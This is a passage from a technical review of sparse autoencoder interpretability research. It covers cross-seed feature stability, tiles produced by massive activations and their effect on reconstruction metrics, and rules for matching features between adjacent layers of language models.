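Runs can differ in their starting weights or in the order of their training data, a distinction Brzozowski and Chung (2026) make in *Ablating Archetypes*. Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights, as did most later work on this question. Dictionaries that also differed in data order would probably share fewer features.

### How much two runs share

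Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using eight billion tokens. By their strict criterion, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same results as one-to-one matching, because most features' one-to-one partners were also their nearest neighbours.

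Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each of the others, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features therefore recur much more reliably than others, and a sharing rate averages over both kinds.

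Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to odd characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature would appear in a second run.

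Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared fewer features when Paulo and Belrose made them wider or allowed more active features, and shared more with longer training. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, since allowing more active features usually reduces absorption. Dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity. Brzozowski and Chung note in *Ablating Archetypes* that another group found TopK more consistent in its own settings. Dead features, which never activate, may explain part of the disagreement, because a dictionary with many of them has fewer features that training could make match across seeds.

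Features also vary with the seed outside language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations and reports a mean cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched features from different seeds.

### A recurrence rate for each feature

To find out which features recur, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They took one dictionary as the reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95:

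recurrence probability = (number of runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

The study used nearest-neighbour matching, and one-to-one matching gave nearly identical matches. It calls a feature stable if its recurrence probability is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than four). The average recurrence probability was about 0.75, and relatively few features had intermediate values. These figures can't be compared directly with the 30% and 42% above, because the dictionaries differ in several ways and the matching ignores encoders.

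The table gives results for several dictionary types at the same layer. Explained variance is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained.

| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
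| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Another table in the paper lists 45% of features as stable and 8% as unstable for a setting with 64 active features, which appears to be next to the third TopK setting. The L1 dictionaries remained more stable than the TopK ones at about equal explained variance, but they needed almost three times as many active features to reach it. Training for longer reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens.

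Stability also varied with depth. At the same dictionary width, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 was 22% at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10, so a comparison between layers needs a seed baseline for each layer. Quadrupling the width cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### What the stable features contribute

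Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features by removing them from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the unstable features being active less often (on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features). Removing the unstable features still lowered explained variance only slightly. When the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing stable features also harmed its next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones.

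Stable features therefore carry most of the information that the reconstruction and the network's predictions depend on, but unstable features may still be useful. Their automatically generated descriptions often concern spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions. A particular fragment of spelling may matter on very few tokens, so removing the feature for it would barely change an average over ordinary text.

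The researchers also used recurrence to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to recur, and trained the result briefly. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, but the method requires training several dictionaries first. During the final training, some features moved towards directions with a lower recurrence probability, evidently because those directions helped with reconstruction.

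### Different features in the same subspace

An unstable feature can describe real structure if more than one set of directions can represent that structure. Suppose a network stores the time of day as a position on a circle, in a plane of activation space. Three decoder directions 120° apart can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active features. The same three directions rotated by 60° can also do this. Each direction in one set is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. If features must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to match, the two dictionaries share none of these features, even though both describe the same plane.

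Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in GPT-2. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions is spread. Unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of a possible 768, compared with about 620 for an equally large sample of stable features. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs.

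However, a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a randomly chosen direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. A classifier gives better evidence that the region recurs. The researchers trained it on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, and it did almost as well on another run.

One test of whether the mechanism could produce this instability used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at strength 1. TopK dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane had a recurrence probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, but the subspaces that different runs learned for them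 were more alike than expected by chance.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46°, so four features spread evenly around a plane would match any direction in it. The dictionaries must have had very few features there, features spread unevenly, or features with components outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues offer the mechanism as one source of instability and do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

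### Encoders that agree with decoders

Training many dictionaries is expensive, and some work from 2026 looks for signs of instability in a single one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, use the dot product of a feature's encoder vector and decoder direction:

alignment score = e(j)·d(j)

If an activation vector consists only of feature j at strength z, it equals z·d(j). An encoder without a bias assigns it the activation z·(e(j)·d(j)), which is correct only if the alignment score, e(j)·d(j), is 1. In the published dictionaries examined, many scores were close to 1, but a substantial group was close to 0. In one MLP dictionary, the score correlated at 0.65 with how closely each feature matched one in a second, larger dictionary, and at 0.32 with interpretability.

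Their remedy, aligned training, fixes every score at 1. The encoder vector becomes

e(j) = A(j) + d(j)·(1 − A(j)·d(j)) / ‖d(j)‖²

where A(j) is a vector that training can change freely. Taking the dot product of both sides with d(j) gives 1, whatever A(j) is. The encoder can still differ from the decoder in every perpendicular direction, so this is a weaker constraint than making the two identical.

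On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 features and 20 active at a time, decoder directions were more similar across seeds in aligned dictionaries than in ordinary ones throughout training. The method also improved reconstruction and almost eliminated dead features, which may explain some of the gain in stability. The tests covered only two language models, and most used 50 million training tokens.

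A good alignment score does not rule out absorption. In the earlier example of absorption, the general "starts with S" feature and the feature for "short" both have an alignment score of exactly 1. Aligned training could therefore produce dictionaries that agree more closely but in which the "starts with S" feature still fails to activate on "short".

### Predicting stability from one run

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used six statistics of a single dictionary to try to predict which of its features would recur under other seeds. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, each with a different seed. They called a feature stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs, and unstable if it had no such match in either. They excluded features that matched in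 only one other run and features that were rarely active.

The table gives each statistic's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one (0.5 is chance).

| Statistic | AUROC alone |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding: mean cosine with the ten most similar decoder directions in the same dictionary | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction contribution: increase in error when the feature is removed | 0.802 |
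| Mean activation when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |

A classifier that used all six statistics scored 0.869. Without retraining, it worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, when the statistics were scaled to Pythia's ranges. Rescaling them to GPT-2's own ranges raised the score to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2.

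The result for crowding surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected every run to find the isolated directions but divide up crowded regions differently. One objection is that a crowded feature might pass the threshold by chance, because the other dictionary is more likely to have a direction nearby in a dense region, even if that direction represents something else.

They tested this in two ways. First, they randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7, and crowding did not predict which features came closest. This rules out density alone as the explanation. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because chance matches would be most likely where both dictionaries are dense in the same place, and the rotation also moves those dense regions apart.

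Lim and colleagues also tested whether matches in crowded regions are accidental. They correlated the activations of each stable feature with those of its match and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was highest among the most crowded features, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 among the most isolated. When they also required a correlation of at least 0.5 before calling a feature stable, the classifier's score hardly changed. These results indicate that most matches in crowded regions of these dictionaries are not accidental. However, all the runs used the same data order, which probably made matches easier to find.

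### Training on less data

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the replacement score described earlier, where 1 means no harm to the network's predictions, was on average only 0.007 lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million.

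By Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, only 2% of the features in the 5-million-token dictionary had a match in the full one. This rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of features even at 5 million tokens, but many of those partners were only loosely similar. One pair was a feature for the word "average" and a feature for mathematical formatting.

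These comparisons probably don't use independent random starts. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if each run had started from its own random weights. Independent runs might share even fewer features. More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge as data increases, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions have the same features, which is not the case in the clock example.

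### Artifacts that recur

Features can also recur because the runs share something besides the network, most clearly a starting point. Archetypal sparse autoencoders build each decoder direction as a weighted average of typical activations, and their developers reported very stable dictionaries. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung point out that the decoders in those runs began as exact copies. They repeated the training on Pythia-160M from different random starts and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between nearest neighbours across runs. After 50 million tokens, the average was about 0.35 for the archetypal version and 0.17 for ordinary TopK, so the constraint had not made separate runs agree. A shared starting point can also affect comparisons across layers, and Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used one seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope.

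Initializing each run independently removes this source of agreement, but every run still trains on the same text with the same loss. Training with more seeds would therefore tend to reproduce both the composite "blue circle" feature and absorption.

A more stable dictionary can even be a worse one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries became more stable as the number of active features (k) fell. Lim and colleagues found the same, with 64% of features stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256, although most features were dead at k = 256. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a dictionary with too few active features mixes concepts that often occur together. A researcher who chooses k only to maximise the sharing rate therefore risks getting dictionaries that mix the same concepts in every run.

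## Dictionary features built to reconstruct one dominant direction

A sharing rate for a whole dictionary counts every feature equally, but researchers usually study the few features that matter most to the network's predictions. In many models, these features are the least likely to recur across seeds, because many of them exist only to help reconstruct a single direction that dominates the activations.

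### Massive activations

That direction comes from a few very large values in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a coordinate of an activation vector massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Massive activations occurred in only two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2, stayed nearly constant through the middle layers and faded in the last few.

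The network depends on these values, but mostly as constants. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference. Tokens with massive activations also become attention sinks, which receive most of the attention from heads in later layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way for a head to do almost nothing, because these tokens pass on very little information.

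*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early MLPs that strongly amplify any token aligned with a particular direction. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that a single coordinate of such an MLP's input controls whether this amplification occurs. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the large values persist.

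The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most around their average. A few tokens with massive activations are enough to determine it. Suppose 1% of tokens have a component of 1,000 along some direction and all other tokens have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 100, this direction accounts for 99% of the total variance.

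Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) explained about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The share can change quickly between adjacent layers. In Pythia-160M it was 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3, then fell to 45% by layer 10. It stayed at about 5% or less in untrained copies of the model, so training produces this direction.

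### Rebuilding one direction from several features

Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and u a unit vector perpendicular to it. A dictionary feature with decoder direction v can reconstruct the activation 60v by itself, with an activation of 60. Two partly aligned features can do it as well:

d(1) = 0.6v + 0.8u

d(2) = 0.6v − 0.8u

50·d(1) + 50·d(2) = 60v

The parts along u cancel. A second training run could use another perpendicular direction, u′, instead of u. The cosine similarity between any feature in the first pair and any feature in the second is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the 0.7 needed for a match, so the two dictionaries share neither feature even though both reconstruct the activation perfectly.

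The TopK loss is the same for all these solutions because it contains only the reconstruction error, which is zero in each case. One or two active features also fit within the limit of 64. There are infinitely many such pairs, since both the angle and the choice of u can vary. An L1 penalty would be lower for the single feature, whose activation is 60, than for the pair, whose activations add up to 100.

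Removing only one feature of the pair also introduces an error along u. Without d(1), the reconstruction is 30v − 40u, which has lost half of v and gained a large component along u that the original activation did not have. Removing both features, however, leaves no error along u.

Some features along PC1 do describe the network. Feature activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs at least two features, v and −v, to represent values on both sides of the average. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that such a pair is the best solution for a single dimension that is active on many inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had reported nearly opposite pairs in GPT-2 but conjectured that they came from a failure of optimisation.

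Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether frequently active features, which often form such pairs, come from the network. They deleted the directions of these features from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what remained. It had far fewer frequently active features than a dictionary trained after deleting the directions of the same number of other features. The dominant direction is therefore real, but the set of partly aligned features that a training run uses to rebuild it is an arbitrary artifact.

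### Important features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features "tiles". They trained TopK dictionaries on five million tokens, with four features per dimension and 64 active at a time, using up to five seeds per model. To rank features by importance, they removed each one from the reconstruction and measured the increase in the network's loss. The table gives cross-seed sharing rates for nine of the ten models. Its last two columns show the effect of two remedies described below.

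| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 after filtering | Top 50 with PC1 removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
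| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In six other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the top 50 were also less likely to have a match than features in the dictionary as a whole.

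The researchers measured a feature's alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, with alignments starting at 0.01 or 0.03. At most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. Features with lower alignment than the tiles recurred at the normal rate, and the few with an alignment of at least 0.6 recurred in every run.

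To find out why removing a tile does so much damage, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 feature into a part along PC1 and a perpendicular part. Removing only the perpendicular part leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact, but in four of the most affected models it still caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, removing only the part along PC1 caused about 1%. The damage therefore comes mainly from breaking the cancellation between tiles, as when d(1) is missing from the pair above.

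Removing many aligned features together can have the opposite effect. Removing 141 of them from Qwen's reconstruction raised its loss by 7.7. Removing only their components along PC1 raised it by 6.1, and removing only the perpendicular components raised it by 0.7. Qwen needs PC1, but the importance of a single tile is a poor measure of that need.

One objection is that setting a feature to zero is an unnatural intervention. When the researchers instead swapped each non-zero activation for another non-zero value of the same feature, the sharing rate of GPT-2's top 50 rose to 83%. The rate reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so the choice of intervention explains much of the problem in GPT-2 but not in every model.

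The failure also occurs only at the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 150 most important features, the sharing rate was already 46%, and across all features, importance and recurrence were weakly positively correlated. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features carry most of the useful information.

### How the usual score hides error

A dominant direction also distorts the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and call everything outside PC1 the content. The squared error and the variance both split into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, so

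FVU(total) = w·FVU(PC1) + (1 − w)·FVU(content)

The dictionaries reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible. Dividing by FVU(total) and rearranging gives

FVU(content) / FVU(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and the ratio is about 893. Multiplying the total FVU of 0.00037 by this ratio gives the content FVU of 0.33 reported earlier. This correction requires a precise value of w, since rounding it to 0.999 would give a ratio of 1,000. Removing PC1 before training lowered the content FVU from 0.33 to 0.22, but raised the total variance explained only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

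The same effect can make equally good dictionaries for adjacent layers look very different. Suppose one dictionary for layer 2 of Pythia-160M and another for layer 3 each reconstruct PC1 fully and leave 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. PC1 accounts for 59% of the variance at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3, so the dictionaries explain about 92% and 98.5% of the total variance.

The correction can reverse a comparison between published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan measured two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, each with about 16,000 features, with an L0 of 114 at layer 9 and 127 at layer 21. The layer 21 dictionary seems better by total FVU (0.181, compared with 0.228 at layer 9), but its content FVU is higher (0.282, compared with 0.236).

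### Removing the direction before training

The most thorough remedy, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, has four steps:

1. Compute the average activation and the direction v of PC1 from the training data.
2. Subtract the average from each activation, then subtract its component along v.
3. Train the dictionary on what remains.
4. Add the removed component and the average back to the reconstruction before passing it to the network.

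Bypass raised the top-50 sharing rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models whose top features had recurred less often than average. Content FVU fell in every model in the table, by 0.8% to 33.9%. In Qwen, replacing the activation with the reconstruction also did 44% less damage to the network's predictions. In ordinary dictionaries, about 63 of the 64 features active on massive tokens had an alignment of at least 0.01, which left almost none for the content.

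The overall sharing rate stayed between 44% and 68% with bypass, so bypass does not make the whole dictionary stable. In Llama 3.1 8B, automatic descriptions of the most important features also became less accurate.

The dictionary also no longer describes PC1, which is not always a constant. Replacing PC1's value with its average for the same token position left GPT-2's loss almost unchanged but raised Qwen's from 2.58 to 4.44. A researcher studying Qwen would therefore need to analyse PC1 separately.

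### Cheaper remedies

**A magnitude penalty** adds an L1 term, with weight β, to the TopK loss. On GPT-2, a β of 0.3 raised top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed L0 and content FVU by less than 1%. The penalty did not replace the tiles with one aligned feature, although the vector example suggests it would. The number of features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and 72% of them now recurred, though they may still be artifacts. The setting is also fragile, since the same β left almost no features active in another GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training.

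**Excluding the first token position** works if the massive activations occur at that position. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen. In Llama, the reduction depends on a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Without that token, PC1's share was still 91% after the exclusion. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar dependence in Mistral-7B, where the massive activations occur at the first punctuation mark unless the text begins with such a token.

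Researchers can instead exclude every token with an unusually long activation vector, wherever it occurs. A dictionary trained this way reconstructs ordinary tokens well but fails on the excluded ones. On GPT-2, its total FVU across all tokens was 3.5, much worse than always predicting the mean activation.

**Filtering afterwards** keeps the trained dictionary and drops every feature with an alignment of at least 0.01 from the importance ranking. This excluded 0.7–3.9% of active features and raised top-50 sharing to 77.5–96%. Delisle and Tan also used the filtered rankings to choose five features, then changed their activations to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B and from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, while Gemma 2 2B stayed at about 65%. Filtering can't repair the reconstruction, though, and it may discard a genuine model feature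 that overlaps with PC1.

### Two layers with different dominant shares

In a separate experiment with two seeds, Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries at three layers of Pythia-1.4B, including the last one, layer 23.

| Layer | PC1's share of variance | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 30% | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 93% | 63% | 8% | 92% |
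| 23 | 11% | 65% | 96% | 92% |

Most of the 50 most important features at layer 12 would probably be missing from a dictionary for layer 23. Most would also be missing from a second dictionary for layer 12, so their absence at layer 23 does not show that the network discarded or rewrote its main variables. The usual reconstruction score is just as misleading for comparing the two layers, because it understates content error by a factor of about 14 at layer 12 and only 1.1 at layer 23.

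A fairer comparison includes w and the content FVU at both layers and excludes PC1 from the importance ranking wherever it dominates. Even then, bypass does not fully solve the problem, as layer 3 shows. There is little reason to use bypass at layer 23, because PC1 is no longer dominant there and removing it may delete ordinary content.

Using bypass at only one layer, or removing a different direction at each, can create a new mismatch. A model feature that overlaps with the removed direction loses part of its direction at one layer and keeps it at the other. Removing both layers' dominant directions from both sets of activations would avoid this, but would also remove some content. Training a single crosscoder on the two layers does not solve the problem, because massive activations destabilise its most important features too.

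## Matching features between one layer and the next

When each layer has its own dictionary, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which features in two dictionaries are the same in order to tell whether a feature persists, appears or disappears between layers. The rule can compare the features' weights, the tokens on which they are active, or written explanations of what they respond to. Different rules can produce different matches for the same dictionaries, and all of them are also affected by differences that come from training the dictionaries.

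### What each rule compares

Suppose the network represents "blue" on exactly the same tokens at two adjacent layers, but the direction for "blue" rotates by 60° between them. The table shows how four common matching rules handle this case.

| Basis of the match | Result for "blue" | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | Cosine of 0.5, usually too low for a match | Ignores when the features are active |
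| Encoder and decoder weights, one-to-one | Large distance, and possibly an unrelated partner | Gives every feature a partner, even if it has no counterpart |
| Activations on shared tokens | Correlation of 1 | Treats two variables that always occur together as one |
| Written explanations | Same meaning, if both explanations are accurate | Explanations are often vague or wrong |

Comparing decoder directions takes little compute because it requires no text. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) object that dictionaries at different layers learn to reconstruct different distributions of activations, so their directions are comparable only if the layers are close. They instead represent a feature by the tokens that activate it most strongly. They take these tokens' activation vectors at one common layer and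 weight each by the feature's activation, which gives a cloud of points. They then compare two features by the Wasserstein distance between their clouds, which measures the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other.

Rotating the decoder direction does not affect this distance, because both clouds lie in the same layer's space. Two features can also be close without being active on the same tokens. This helps when one dictionary has split a feature, but it may also cause separate features to be matched because they respond to similar text.

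Features can also be matched using the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder vector, which estimates the link between them. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, and reports stronger correspondence between adjacent layers than other methods. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin caution that their training objective partly rewards high correspondence scores, so they treat interventions on the features as the main independent evidence.

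Two features can also match closely in direction but affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting separately how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many change the output in the same way when removed.

### One-to-one matching on Gemma 2

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the weights of two dictionaries. They applied it mainly to Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. The JumpReLU thresholds τ(j) in these dictionaries tend to rise through the network as activation vectors get longer, so Balagansky and colleagues first "fold" them into the weights:

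folded encoder vector = e(j) / τ(j)

folded bias = b(j) / τ(j)

folded decoder direction = τ(j)·d(j)

Every threshold is now 1 and the reconstruction is unchanged, but the length of each decoder vector reflects the scale of its feature's activations.

Folding also changes which features matter most to the pairing. If the original decoder directions have length 1, the squared distance between the folded decoder vectors of features i and j is

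τ(i)² + τ(j)² − 2·τ(i)·τ(j)·cosine(i, j)

A one-to-one pairing uses every feature once, so the τ(i)² and τ(j)² terms add up to the same total however the features are paired. Minimising the decoder distance therefore means maximising the total of τ(i)·τ(j)·cosine(i, j), which gives features with high thresholds more weight. The distance for a single pair is harder to interpret. Two identical directions with thresholds of 1 and 3 have a squared distance of 4, while two perpendicular directions with thresholds of 1 have a squared distance of 2.

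To check the matches, the researchers asked a language model whether the published descriptions of paired features had the same meaning. Folding improved the results, and pairs with smaller distances were more likely to have the same meaning. When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and the number rose only after layer 10.

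Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failure in early layers mainly to differences in L0. Their dictionaries for the first five layers had L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125. When they chose dictionaries with more similar values, the matched features explained more of the next layer's variance. But L0 stayed between 68 and 73 in layers 5 to 9, so differences in L0 can't explain the lack of matching descriptions there. The researchers also suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions unreliable.

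A second test omitted a layer of the network. The researchers encoded the activation before that layer, renumbered the features according to the match, decoded them with the next dictionary and passed the result on. From layer 10 onwards, this increased the network's loss only slightly.

The result is weak evidence that the matches are correct, because activations in adjacent layers are so similar. The network did at least as well when the researchers passed on the earlier layer's ordinary reconstruction without matching any features. Matching added errors at lower layers and did no better than the unmatched version at later ones.

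As L0 increased at layers 20 and 21, the variance explained by the matched features peaked at an L0 of about 70 and fell when more than 100 features were active, although the network's loss continued to improve. The versions without matching had no such peak. Estimates of persistence therefore depend on L0, even when it is similar in both layers. The peak doesn't identify the correct L0, since mixed features can also match well.

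### Correlated activations in GPT-2

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features by their activations instead of their weights. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and correlated every feature with every feature at the next layer, using published dictionaries with 24,576 features each. They called a feature "passed through" if its correlation with some feature at the next layer was at least 0.95. One feature for words about panic had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with its successors through the early layers.

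More than half of the features at each layer had no such partner, rising to 80% in later layers. The correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict, though. If a rare feature is either on or off, and its counterpart at the next layer is active on only a fraction s of the same tokens, their correlation is about √s. It therefore falls below the threshold if absorption removes just a tenth of the tokens.

Two dictionaries for the same layer could easily differ by that much. In the study by Lim and colleagues, even features that recurred across seeds had a median activation correlation of 0.90 with their matches, so at least half would fail this test although the layer was the same. Those dictionaries came from a different model and used TopK, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent turnover in GPT-2 could come from training the dictionaries.

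Balcells and colleagues checked one alternative explanation for the missing features, that the next dictionary left out features still in the residual stream. If so, those features' directions should remain in the next dictionary's reconstruction error. They found no evidence of this and suggest that the missing features may have split or merged. The check would miss a variable that had moved to a new direction.

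To find combinations of features, the researchers used two further measures:

- **Necessity** is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.
- **Sufficiency** is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.

A later feature resembles a logical AND of two earlier ones if both are almost always active when it is. For example, a feature for Baltic places and another for place names, especially Estonian ones, were both active at layer 1 whenever a feature for "Estonia" was active at layer 2. The later feature resembles an OR if either earlier one almost guarantees that it is active. Some features also seemed to become more specialised. For example, a layer 2 feature for "evidence" in law, economics and science led to a layer 4 feature for evidence in court.

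All three patterns can arise between dictionaries even if the network passes its variables along unchanged. A composite such as "blue circle" in the later dictionary looks like an AND of "blue" and "circle". A split in the earlier dictionary looks like an OR, and a split in the later one looks like specialisation. Balcells and colleagues describe their graph as primarily correlational, and found only a weak relationship between correlation and the effect of removing the earlier feature.

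### Feature flow

A direction that is new at a layer should also appear in what the layer adds to the stream. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) therefore compares each feature in the stream after a layer with dictionaries for the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. It takes the highest decoder cosine in each dictionary and classifies the feature as follows.

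| Best match before the layer | Best match in attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | "Translated": the layer passes the feature on |
| High | High | "Processed": the layer changes or adds to the feature |
| Low | High | "Newborn": the layer creates the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity does not explain the origin |

Laptev and colleagues checked these classes on Gemma 2 2B by recording which matched predecessors were active together with each feature. Up to about layer 5, many features had no active predecessor or only one in the earlier stream. After layer 18, fewer features had an active predecessor only in the MLP output, and more had one only in the earlier stream. The researchers take this as a sign that later layers create fewer new features.

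Matching a feature to the layer's attention or MLP output is a better test of novelty than the lack of an earlier match. If the layer adds nothing and only the second dictionary contains "blue circle", the composite has no attention or MLP output to match, so it can't count as newborn. It could still count as a translated version of "blue", since their cosine is 0.707. The test can still wrongly label a feature newborn if the MLP strengthens a variable that the earlier dictionary failed to learn.

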